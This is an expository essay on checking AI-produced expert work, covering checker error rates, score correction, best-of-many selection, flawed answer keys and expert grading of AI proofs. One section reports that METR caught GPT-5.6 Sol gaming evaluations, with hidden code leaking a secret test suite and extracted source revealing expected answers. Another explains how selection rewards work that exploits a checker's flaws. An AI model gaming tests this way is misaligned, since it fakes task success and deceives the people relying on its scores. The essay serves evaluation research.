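# Checking AI work that needs expert judgement, and how the standard for acceptable work changes

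## What does checking expert work involve, and when is it easier than producing it?

Checking work means deciding whether to accept it. Referees do this with mathematical proofs, senior engineers with a colleague's code, and law firm partners with a junior's memorandum. Checkers have usually done the same kind of work themselves, and they could once assume that the author spent far longer writing than they would spend reading.

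AI systems have undermined that assumption because they now write proofs, programs and specialist analyses in minutes or hours, and the output tends to look competent whether or not it is right. Often only an expert can tell if it is right, but checking is slow and experts don't always agree. It therefore matters what checking involves and how much time and effort it takes.

A *checker* is any person, test suite or program that accepts or rejects a piece of work. The *ground truth* is the correct verdict, which the checker is meant to reach but may never be able to confirm. The *standard* is the set of criteria the work must meet and how well it must meet them.

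### Programs, answer keys and expert readers

In a mechanical check, a program reports whether the work passes, so nobody has to read it and each further check takes almost no effort. A few lines of code can check a completed sudoku by testing that every row, column and box holds each digit from 1 to 9 once. A test suite feeds inputs to a piece of software and compares the results with the expected ones. Lean, a proof checker, checks proofs written in a formal language.

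A check by reference compares the work with an *answer key*, a stored list of correct answers. Many benchmarks, the standard question sets that researchers use to measure AI systems, work this way. The blog essay *rethinking verifiability* distinguishes coding tasks, which can come with their own tests, from competition maths problems, which can be checked only by someone who already has the answer. Someone has to write the key, though, and listing every acceptable answer in advance is harder than recognising one on sight. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) finds that AI models leave out acceptable answers when they write such lists. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that language models sometimes reach a right final answer through wrong steps, so matching the key is necessary but not sufficient for a sound solution.

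The remaining option is for an expert to read the work and judge it, which can take hours. Pandit and colleagues hired mathematically trained annotators to mark every step, 1,860 in all, of 200 solutions to olympiad-level problems written by three leading AI models of 2025. A step that relied on another claim got no credit unless the solution had justified that claim. Each solution went through an initial marking and three rounds of review. The work took more than 500 hours, or about two and a half person-hours per solution, even though the annotators had official solutions beside them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the three models, took up to fifteen minutes to write a solution.

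The marking also shows why reading a sample of the steps isn't enough. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct from beginning to end.

Real checks mix these kinds. The annotators used a reference while exercising judgement, and every test suite also depends on judgement, because an engineer had to decide which inputs were worth testing. Two engineers would be unlikely to write the same tests for the same system, so a program that passes has met one particular view of what matters.

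### The qualities a checker judges

The term "good work" covers several separate qualities: correctness, importance, clarity, credit to earlier sources, and ease of later use. AI mathematics from 2026 includes some clear examples of work that has some of these qualities but not others.

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture about the planar unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős had conjectured an upper limit in 1946, and the model used tools from a distant part of number theory to construct arrangements that exceed it. According to *Automation Without Understanding* (2026), nine mathematicians published a companion paper the same day that verified the argument's correctness and made it clearer by rewriting it in the language human mathematicians use. One of them,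 the Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers, wrote that if a human had submitted the result to the *Annals of Mathematics*, he would have recommended it without hesitation. His judgement was mostly about the result's importance, which line-by-line verification could not have established.

In January 2026 another OpenAI model, GPT-5.2 Pro, produced proofs for several other problems on Erdős's list. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), problem 397 turned out to be a question from the 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, so even a flawless proof would not be a discovery. Problem 728 was open, but according to the same survey it was minor and was solved with known methods.

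Problem 728 raises a further difficulty, because checkers must know what question a solution is meant to answer. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) records that the problem's wording on the website was vague at the time and that Erdős's intended meaning was unclear, so somebody had to decide what would count as solving it. Someone also had to check whether the solution was new. A contributor who had previously found earlier solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved searched for one here and found none. This is decent evidence of novelty, though a failed search can never be conclusive.

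*From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a larger screening, in which an AI system and then human experts went through 700 Erdős conjectures labelled "open". They counted 13 as addressed. Five of these looked like new solutions, and the answers to the other eight were already in the literature. A checker who required solutions to be new as well as correct would therefore have counted five successes instead of 13.

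Ease of later use is the hardest of these qualities to observe when the work is checked. A program can return the right outputs but be very hard to modify a year later, and a proof can be correct but use a method that nobody manages to apply to other problems.

### A sudoku, a ten-page proof and a ten-year forecast

People who think about delegating work to AI often rely on the claim that checking work is generally easier than producing it. If that's true, humans can supervise systems that do things humans couldn't do themselves.

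Sudoku is the usual example of work that is easier to check than to produce. Solving a puzzle means trying many candidates against interlocking constraints, while checking a finished grid only requires reading through its rows, columns and boxes. Computer scientists make the idea precise by defining two classes of problems. Roughly, P contains the problems a computer can quickly solve, and NP contains those for which it can quickly check a proposed solution. Nearly everyone in the field believes that some NP problems are outside P, though nobody has proved it. This gives only limited support to the claim that checking is generally easier, because NP by definition includes only problems whose solutions are quick to check, and how much of the world's work fits that definition is a separate question.

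Work outside complexity theory also supports the idea that checking can be easier than producing. *The Future of Facts* (2026) distinguishes the computational gap from a factual one, the difference between recalling a name and picking it out of a list. For web research, *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) compared the number of tool calls AI systems make to find an answer with the number they make to check one, and found that the gap widens as the questions get harder. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) extends the argument to creative work, where a writer has to search for something both good and new while a reader need only react to it. It adds that the reader's judgement of quality is approximate, so picking the best-rated draft raises the expected quality but doesn't guarantee that the draft is good.

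A ten-page proof is harder to classify. The reader doesn't have to find the proof but must still follow every step. How long checking takes depends on whether there is a mistake and whether anyone has pointed it out. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the AI alignment researcher Jan Leike says that confirming a software bug that an AI system has pointed out is much easier than finding it. That seems right, and it carries over to proofs. But if the proof is sound, there is no error to point out, and a reader who wants to be sure has to go through all ten pages. The general claim that checking is easier than producing is therefore far more secure for confirming a reported error than for confirming that a proof has no errors.

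A ten-year forecast is harder to check than to produce. Anyone can write "this technology will supply a fifth of the country's electricity in ten years" in a few seconds, but no one will know whether it is right until the ten years have passed. The economist Robin Hanson, in *What Info Is Verifiable?*, calls information verifiable when a contract can refer to it and a court can enforce the terms, as with tomorrow's rain. A sharply worded forecast passes that test, but that doesn't help someone who has to act on it this year. For now, an expert can assess only the reasoning and data behind it. Even once the outcome is known, if the forecaster gave a 70% chance, a single result can't show whether 70% was the right number.

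### Wei's verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei proposes a "law" based on these differences in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. It holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. This is because in reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training updates it to favour whatever was judged good. When judging is fast, accurate and takes few resources, the model can receive many informative updates.

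Wei names five properties that make a task verifiable in this sense. The three examples fare very differently on them.

| Property | Sudoku | Ten-page proof | Ten-year forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes | Largely on correctness, less on importance | On the outcome, if the wording is sharp |
| A verdict takes seconds | Yes | No, it takes hours of expert time | No, it takes ten years |
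| Many solutions can go through at once | Yes | Only as many as there are free experts | Yes, once the date arrives |
| The verdict tracks quality closely | Yes | Fairly well, with a careful reader | Poorly for a single forecast |
| Solutions are easy to rank | No, a grid is right or wrong | No | Only over many forecasts |

Wei gives examples of work that is as hard to check as to produce, or harder. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. His example closest to the forecast is a novel diet, which can be proposed in one sentence but would take years to test. He also observes that people can make a task easier to check by doing work beforehand, such as preparing an answer key or a test suite.

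Wei's evidence for the law is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify, and AI systems have solved most of them so far. This is suggestive, but benchmarks aren't a representative sample of tasks. As he says, a benchmark without the first four properties would be unlikely to become popular, so the record includes few hard-to-verify tasks, and we can't use it to judge how AI has fared on them.

Proofs are a better test of the law, and the result fits poorly with a strict reading of it. An ordinary written proof lacks most of the five properties. Yet *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that in July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model wrote natural-language proofs for five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which former medallists marked as a gold-medal score. The unit distance result followed ten months later. Perhaps skill that models acquire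 on checkable problems carries over to less checkable ones, or perhaps the laboratories have found ways to grade written proofs efficiently enough for training. We can infer only a limited amount from the law about forecasts, legal advice or medicine, because it doesn't specify how much carry-over to expect.

How easy a task is to check also depends on which version of it people have in mind. *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (2025), a survey that takes up Wei's idea, classes mathematics and programming as "easy to verify", but not healthcare and creative writing, because judging them may need expert knowledge. That is fair when the mathematics has a final answer or the code has a test suite. But proofs that someone has to read are much closer to healthcare, judging by the 500 hours behind *Hard2Verify*.

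### Wentworth's refrigerator

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (June 2024), John Wentworth rejects the claim that verifying solutions is generally easy, a view he attributes to Paul Christiano. Both men research AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people actually want. Wentworth's evidence comes from the objects in his own house. He says that if he researched one at random in depth, such as the keyboard, the carpet or the refrigerator, he would usually find faults that make his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. He didn't notice them when buying because he didn't know where to look, and makers have no reason to spend money fixing faults that buyers don't notice. He expects alignment research that people delegate to AI to have the same problem, with flaws that matter but that nobody spots.

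The discussion under the essay adds cases in which the work itself doesn't contain the information needed to judge it. If a hundred people each build one part of a product and its single launch fails, an observer can't tell from the failure alone whether the person who made one particular connector did the job properly. A reader can look for signs of statistical trickery in a biology paper but can't tell from the paper alone whether the effect it reports is real. When a contractor delivers a large piece of code, specifying what it should do precisely enough for a machine to check takes as much work as writing the code.

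Checking can be harder than producing. In an extreme example from computability theory, writing a computer program that eventually stops is trivial, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide whether any given program will stop. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) describes a more everyday case. When a question has many right answers, someone answering it needs to find only one, while a checker must know exactly which answers count as right. Checking stays easy if a simple rule separates right answers from wrong ones, however many right answers there are. For example, if the question asks for any odd number, everyone can recognise a right answer.

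There are good replies to Wentworth. Buyers only need to choose a refrigerator with less effort than it would take to build one. Nearly everybody manages that, and it doesn't require finding every fault. One commenter on the essay makes a similar point and reports that popular products mostly turn out to be cleverly designed when examined closely. In the halting example, whoever asked for the program can reject anything that doesn't obviously stop, or demand a proof that it does. On the household evidence, Wentworth concedes that testing his view properly would take costly research into many different things. His one worked case, a dispute over portable air conditioners, is thin support for a claim about most goods most of the time.

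Much of this dispute comes from conflating two claims. The relative claim is that checking takes less work than producing. The absolute claim is that checking takes little enough work that people will actually do it, and do it well. Both hold for the sudoku. For the ten-page proof, the relative claim holds, at least for a mathematician who would otherwise have to find the proof, but the absolute claim often doesn't. Both fail for the forecast, and Wentworth's diagnosis doesn't fully explain why, because even a checker who knew exactly where to look would have to wait.

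AI also changes the comparison between checking work and producing it, which used to be between a human reader and a human author. When an AI produces the work in fifteen minutes and an expert needs two and a half hours to check it, checking can be the more expensive part of the job even if it is intellectually easier.

### Credence goods

In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, the economists Darby and Karni (1973) used the term *credence goods* for purchases that buyers can't reliably judge even after using them. This added a category to an existing classification. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, illustrate the older categories with petrol, which buyers already know, clothes, which they can inspect before paying, and wine, which they learn about by drinking it.

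Car repair is the standard example of expert work that the buyer can only partly check. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes an owner whose car runs again after a mechanic replaces the engine. The owner can tell that the problem is gone, but not whether a small adjustment would have been enough. The seller may do too little, do too much, or charge for work that was never done. *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) attributes these problems to the seller having expertise that the buyer lacks, and to the savings from having the same person diagnose and fix the fault.

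The evidence that this matters is reasonably good. A Swiss study that Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite found the average person a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Doctors' families may differ from other people in health and habits, so that comparison alone isn't decisive. A field experiment with taxis in Athens, which Chiu and Karni report, provides stronger evidence. Drivers took passengers who knew less about the route on significantly longer detours.

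A lot of AI work is a credence good, meaning that its users can't fully judge its quality even after they receive it. For example, a user asks a system to fix a fault in a program and the fault disappears, but the user can't tell whether the fix was right or whether it opened a security hole elsewhere. An AI system may have no equivalent of a mechanic's profit motive, so economists' predictions about fraud don't automatically apply. But the buyer still can't judge the work, and on Wentworth's account of household goods, that is enough for unintended faults to survive. Whether something is a credence good also depends on the buyer. A ten-page proof is one for the company that commissions it, but much less so for a specialist in the field.

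Dulleck and Kerschbamer open with the folk advice to ask a mechanic to put the replaced part in the boot of the car. This works because the old part is evidence that is easy to inspect and takes the mechanic very little effort to provide. Asking for a proof along with a program applies the same idea to software.

### What each reader pays for

In *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification*, Ma (2026) breaks the work of checking a scientific paper into parts. A reader has to identify the central claims, find the evidence for each, work out the assumptions (including unstated ones), test whether the evidence supports the claims, judge the methods, and keep track of the limitations.

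Ma argues that a reviewer who knows the field can often form a preliminary view of a paper's novelty and significance from the abstract and a figure. The Erdős problems are a reason for caution about novelty, though. Knowing the field was apparently not enough to recognise a question from a 2012 selection test, and the eight solutions already in the literature were to problems that a specialist database still listed as open.

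Ma expects most of the effort of checking to go into validity, meaning whether the evidence and reasoning support the claims. An author starts with something like a network of claims, the results that support them, and the assumptions behind those results. Much of that structure is lost when the author turns it into prose, so the reader has to rebuild it before testing any of it. Ma adds that an AI-written paper may never have had such a network behind it.

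The author organises the argument once, but each referee, and each later user who wants to be sure of it, has to reconstruct it. If twenty people each spend three hours on a paper, checking it takes sixty hours in total. An author who spends five extra hours to save each of them half an hour saves five hours overall. Across a whole field, the total checking time is the time per paper multiplied by the number of papers, and it has to stay within the hours that the community has. Ma's worry is that the effort of writing used to keep the number of papers down by itself, and that AI has removed this limit without making checking comparably easier.

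Ma proposes that authors publish the network alongside the paper, as a graph of claims, evidence and assumptions that a reviewer can inspect piece by piece. Ma calls the benefit an untested hypothesis, and somebody could fabricate a plausible graph just as they could fabricate plausible prose. *Hard2Verify* also gives reason to doubt Ma's claim that prose is what makes validity time-consuming to check. Its solutions were already divided into steps, because the prompt had asked for that, but marking each solution still took two and a half person-hours. The steps show a reader where to look, but somebody still has to decide whether each one follows.

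Readers can avoid repeating a check by trusting someone who has already done it. In the companion paper on the unit distance problem, nine mathematicians reconstructed the argument and published it in a form that others can follow, so a later reader can rely on their verdict or retrace their work with less effort. Most work never gets nine such readers, and when only one person checks it, everyone who relies on that person's verdict inherits that person's mistakes.

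## What does an unreliable checker do to a measured score?

A checker's mistakes also affect the scores reported for AI systems. "The system solved 60% of the tasks" normally means that a checker accepted 60% of its answers. The percentage accepted equals the percentage solved only if the checker makes no mistakes or wrongly accepts as many answers as it wrongly rejects.

A checker can accept bad work or reject good work. Its *false acceptance rate*, written *b* in the formulas below, is the share of bad work it accepts. Its *false rejection rate* is the share of good work it rejects. Instead of the false rejection rate, the formulas use *a*, the share of good work the checker accepts, because this makes them simpler; *a* is 100% minus the false rejection rate.

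### From true quality to measured score

Let *p* be the *base rate*, the share of good work among everything submitted. Good work that gets through makes up *pa* of the total, and bad work that gets through makes up (1 − *p*)*b*. Adding them gives the measured acceptance rate, *m*:

*m* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

An unreliable checker might accept 90% of good work and 20% of bad work. If 30% of a system's answers are good, the checker accepts 27% + 14% = 41% of them. If 80% of a later system's answers are good, it accepts 72% + 4% = 76%. The measured score rises by 35 percentage points, although the share of good answers rises by 50.

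Rewriting the formula as *m* = *b* + *p*(*a* − *b*) explains the missing 15 points. Each extra point of true quality raises the measured score by *a* − *b*, which here is 0.7 of a point. The measured score can therefore range only from 20%, for a system that gets everything wrong, to 90%, for a flawless one.

| True share of good work | Share the checker accepts | Share of accepted work that is good |
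|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23.5% | 19% |
| 30% | 41% | 66% |
| 67% | 67% | 90% |
| 80% | 76% | 95% |
| 95% | 86.5% | 99% |

The measured score is too high for weak systems and too low for strong ones. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) derive the true score at which the measured score is correct, which is *b* / (*b* + 1 − *a*), or two thirds for this checker. They study *model graders*, AI models that grade the output of AI systems, and warn that some reported improvements may come from the grader's errors.

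At the crossing point, the score is exactly right even though the checker misjudges about 13% of the items. Errors also partly cancelled in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which used a model grader to decide whether items that AI systems had recommended existed in a catalogue. The grader made 8 false acceptances and 16 false rejections, but these 24 errors moved the overall rate by only four percentage points. So a checker can be accurate enough to measure a system but too inaccurate to decide which of its answers to use.

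### Correcting the score

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the raw share of positive tests is "a bad estimate" and gave the adjustment. It's the formula above, solved for *p*:

*p* = (*m* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

For the measured 41%, this gives (0.41 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 0.3, which is the true 30%. For the 76% it gives 80%.

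To correct the score, we need estimates of *a* and *b*. These usually come from having experts judge a sample of the work and comparing their verdicts with the checker's. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, show how uncertain the corrected result can be. In a study in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Separate validation data included 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive. The correction lowered the estimated rate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points, larger than the estimate. If two of those 32 people had tested positive instead of one, the corrected rate would have been below zero.

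The correction gives an impossible answer like that whenever the measured rate is lower than the false acceptance rate used in the calculation. This happened in the catalogue study, which had only three labelled examples of films outside the catalogue from which to estimate the grader's errors. Three of the four corrected rates for that catalogue came out negative. The correction also fails when *a* equals *b*, because the checker then accepts good and bad work equally often and its acceptance rate contains no information about quality.

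More expert labels make the corrected score more precise, but they take a lot of work. Marking 200 solutions for *Hard2Verify* took more than 500 hours. If experts labelled 100 good and 100 bad items for the example checker, a corrected score of 30% would still be uncertain by about eight points in either direction, according to the variance formula from Lee and colleagues, however many answers the checker itself marked. The correction also treats the experts' verdicts as the ground truth, so any mistakes they make carry over into *a* and *b*.

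A worse problem is that *a* and *b* may differ from one AI system to the next. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the share of good answers changes, provided that the checker's verdict depends only on whether an answer is correct. That condition may not hold, because a newer system may write wrong answers that are much more convincing. Suppose two systems both get 50% right, but the checker accepts 20% of the older system's bad answers and 40% of the newer one's. The measured scores are 55% and 65%. Correcting both with the older system's error rates gives 50% and 64%, which widens the false gap between them from 10 points to 14.

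*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a much more extreme real example. Two model graders marked answers by two small AI models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to questions from a benchmark covering many academic subjects. In biology, Gemma was truly ahead by 4.8 points. With Mistral Large as the grader, the raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates put it 33 points behind. The 95% interval for the corrected gap ran from 49 to 19 points behind, so the wrong result looked both large and certain.

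This happened because the grader barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The difference *a* − *b* was 0.38 for Qwen but only 0.09 for Gemma, and the correction divides by that difference. Estimating the error rates separately for each model removed the false certainty, but the new interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. PPI++, which relies more on the human-labelled answers and less on the grader, got the direction right but put Gemma 14.9 points ahead, about three times the true lead.

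Fiedler chose biology as the bad case and mathematics as the well-behaved one, so we can't infer from the study how often corrections go this badly wrong. Even in mathematics, the models were practically tied and the grader's error rates for them looked similar enough to share, yet the raw scores put Gemma 4.6 points behind and the shared correction increased the gap to 8.9. Correcting scores is better than ignoring the grader's errors, but comparing two systems requires labelled answers from both.

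### When good work is rare

Even with a decent checker, most accepted work can be wrong if nearly all the submitted work is wrong. Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 proofs and 50 are correct. The example checker accepts 45 of the correct proofs and 190 of the 950 incorrect ones, so only 45 of the 235 accepted proofs (19%) are correct. With the same checker, 95% of accepted work was correct when 80% of submissions were correct.

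A 20% false acceptance rate means that the checker accepts 20% of bad work, not that 20% of accepted work is bad. Someone holding an accepted proof wants to know how likely it is to be good. That probability is *pa* / *m*, which depends on the base rate as well as on the checker.

The base rate of correct answers to open research problems is probably very low. The screening of 700 Erdős conjectures counted 13 as addressed. If an AI system had submitted answers to all 700 and only 13 had been right, this checker would have passed about 12 right answers and 137 wrong ones.

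Reducing false acceptances helps far more than reducing false rejections. If the checker accepted every correct proof instead of 90% of them, the share of accepted proofs that are correct would rise only from 19% to 21%. To raise that share to 50%, the false acceptance rate would have to fall from 20% to below 5%.

Adding a second checker with the same error rates would cut the share of bad proofs accepted to 4% if the two made their mistakes independently, and about half of the proofs that passed both would be correct. In practice, more bad proofs would probably pass both, because mistakes tend to cluster on particular items. A proof with a well-hidden gap, for example, is likely to fool both readers. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), an analysis of how to divide computing effort between making attempts and checking them, also notes that repeated AI checks of one answer aren't independent.

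### Picking the best of many attempts

Many AI systems now run inside a *harness*, code that runs a model on a task, often with repeated attempts and self-checks. A common design is to make many attempts and submit one that a checker accepts. If the checker is perfect and each attempt has an independent 5% chance of being right, this design submits a right answer 40% of the time with ten attempts and 99% of the time with a hundred.

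*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* calculates how a flawed checker affects a harness that submits a random accepted attempt and fails the task if no attempt is accepted. With the example checker, ten attempts produce an accepted answer on 93% of tasks, so anyone who trusted the checker would report a score of 93%. The submitted answer is actually right on only 18% of tasks. More attempts barely help, because only 19% of accepted attempts are right however many there are.

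The effect on the score depends on the number of attempts multiplied by the false acceptance rate. If the checker accepted only one bad answer in a thousand, false acceptances could lower the score of a harness that makes ten attempts by at most one percentage point. With a thousand attempts, the same checker could lower the score much more. A checker that seemed fine in a small test can therefore become inadequate when someone uses more computing power to make more attempts.

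Real tasks also vary in difficulty, so a solution that passes only after many attempts is especially likely to be wrong. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) examined programming tasks on which models kept trying until their code passed a test suite. The false positive rate, which is how often code passed but was wrong, rose with the number of attempts. It rose even though the model doesn't remember its earlier attempts, because the model solves the easy tasks early and code that passes on the remaining hard ones is more likely to be wrong. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts rechecked accepted solutions to mathematical reasoning problems and found the same pattern.

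If wrong answers do harm, it may be best not to try. In the 5% example, submitting answers is worthwhile on average only if the value of a right answer is more than four times the harm of a wrong one. Making more attempts can't change that, because it doesn't change the share of accepted answers that are right. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* also concludes that the best number of attempts is sometimes zero.

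Selection also favours work that benefits from the checker's flaws, even if the system isn't trying to exploit them. Suppose a test suite doesn't include an empty file. A program that crashes only on empty files will pass, and the more attempts a harness makes, the more likely it is to produce one. The effect is stronger when the checker gives scores and the harness submits the highest-scoring attempt. Each score reflects both the quality of the work and the checker's error, so the highest of a thousand scores tends to include a large error in the attempt's favour. If the attempts are about equally good, the checker's error almost entirely determines which one the harness submits.

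*Large Language Monkeys* (2024), which studied sampling on a very large scale, gave early evidence of this limit. As the number of attempts grew, models produced right answers to more problems, but the number of problems for which common selection methods picked a right answer grew more slowly. These methods included taking the most frequent answer and using an AI model trained to score solutions. Reinforcement learning adds to the problem because it repeats the selection many times during training.

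### Wrong answers in the answer key

*Large Language Monkeys* also found a school maths problem with an incorrect answer key. It was the only problem in its set for which one of the models never produced the "correct" answer in 10,000 attempts. The key rejected good work every time, even though answer keys seem like the most reliable kind of checker. Audits of the programming benchmark SWE-bench have found that test suites can also reject good work.

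Errors in the answer key mostly lower *a*. A system rarely gives the same wrong answer as the key, so an error seldom adds a point to a bad system's score, but it usually makes a good system lose one. If a tenth of the answers in a key are wrong, a flawless system scores about 90%.

Errors can be much more widespread. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, and a program compares each submitted answer with the stored one. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a thorough human review would follow. A month later, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, having found errors in 42% of the original 350.

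The changelog doesn't separate wrong answers from faulty wording, so we can't work out exactly how much the errors lowered scores. If every error had caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, a flawless system would have scored 58% on the old version. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a repost of Epoch's announcements, reports that scores rose while rankings stayed broadly similar. When an existing model's score rises because the answer key was corrected, the old score was too low and the model is no more capable than before. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) nonetheless presented the new version as showing a significant increase in AI's mathematical capabilities.

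*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced an exam of the same name, a set of 2,500 difficult, automatically graded questions from many subjects. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI systems for searching scientific literature, audited the chemistry and biology questions using human experts and AI. It judged about 29% of the answers to be wrong or misleading in light of published research, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The original expert reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check the answers fully. The exam's makers later put the error rate at 18% after their own check. The two figures can't both be right for the same questions and the same standard, which shows how much an error rate for expert questions depends on who does the audit.

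For *HLE-Verified* (2026), Zhai, Wang and colleagues had outside experts screen every question in this widely used exam, and had AI models attempt each one eight times as a cross-check. Where a question seemed repairable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections and a further group of experts decided between them. The researchers found 668 questions sound and revised 1,143, though some revisions affected only the explanation and not the problem or the answer. They couldn't establish whether the other 689 questions, more than a quarter of the exam, and their answers were valid.

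The revisions raised models' scores by 7 to 10 points on average. GPT-5.2 went from 33% to 43% on the text-only questions, and from 14% to 52% on those where the team had changed the problem or answer. The seven models in the published results stayed in the same order, but DeepSeek-V3.2 gained about 11 points and Gemini 3 Pro about 8. Faulty answer keys seem to distort scores more than rankings, presumably because a wrong key penalises every system that would have answered correctly. The team works at Alibaba, which makes one of the seven models, but that model's gain was unremarkable.

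Correcting an answer key can involve choosing which standard to apply. One question in the exam concerned speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects it. The question asked what share of the draft is accepted if both are the same model. The original answer was less than 100%, because different hardware operations round numbers differently. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, which is the theoretical result. That's a sensible reading, but an engineer who ran the experiment might well have measured less than 100%.

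How auditors find errors also matters. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 research-level mathematics questions assembled by 49 mathematicians. Contributors had to write out a worked solution, which revealed mistakes in several cases. An AI review after the workshop still flagged 16 possible problems, which led to 12 mostly minor revisions, and the organisers removed three questions. During later test runs, the question writers corrected four more answers, three of them to the answer GPT-5.5 Pro had given.

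The fourth corrected answer differed from the model's, so the mathematicians weren't simply deferring to it. But people have most reason to re-examine an answer key when a strong model disagrees with it. If the model makes the same mistake as the key, no disagreement prompts anyone to check. Audits that start from disagreements will therefore find errors that lower scores more easily than errors that raise them, so scores on a corrected benchmark may be slightly too high.

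### GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons

Sometimes a score depends on what counts as success, even when everyone knows what the system did. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a system completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this length is the time a person would need, not how long the system runs.

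METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR counts an attempt as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret test suite. In another, Sol extracted source code that showed the expected answer. A program that only compared answers would have accepted this work.

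| How METR treats detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

The model and its attempts are the same in all three rows, yet the highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest. Counting cheating as failure measures how often Sol did the task as asked, which is what someone delegating work usually wants to know. But it may understate Sol's ability, because Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly if the loophole hadn't been there. Discarding the attempts where Sol cheated avoids guessing about that, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Counting cheating as success shows what a careless checker would have reported.

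Even the lowest figure depends on a checker, because METR can only mark down the cheating it detects. METR also believes the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often a model cheats, so the same model could score differently under different instructions. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

METR judged that Sol's abilities in software and research weren't significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

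## How do expert referees grade AI-written proofs, and how far do they agree?

To estimate a checker's error rates, we have to compare its verdicts with those of experts. Experts are also often the only checkers for proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, so we need to know how they reach their verdicts and how often two of them agree. The best public evidence comes from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on problems they have solved but not yet published. It held three rounds in 2026.

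### Ten problems and a message board

In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published *First Proof*, a set of ten questions from their own research. They had a proof of roughly five pages or less for each question, and kept the proofs encrypted until 13 February so that no AI system could look them up. Anyone could try the questions until then. The group set no formal grading scheme. A question can have several valid proofs or counterexamples, so somebody who knows the field has to read each submission.

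Mathematicians discussed the submissions on a message board. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the organisers soon found some solutions nearly impossible to vet. They also couldn't always tell how much of the work the AI had done by itself. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the mathematician Daniel Litt estimates that the models together solved "maybe eight" of the ten problems but also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage".

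OpenAI published its attempts on 14 February. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports two counts from the company, both based on feedback from experts. The first was at least five proofs with a high chance of being correct. The second, from chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, was at least six, adding problem 2. Other mathematicians soon pointed to possible holes in at least one of the six. First Proof didn't grade the February solutions, so there is no official count to compare with OpenAI's. Pachocki described the attempt as a week's side project whose method left a lot to be desired.

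### Would the referee need to see the correction?

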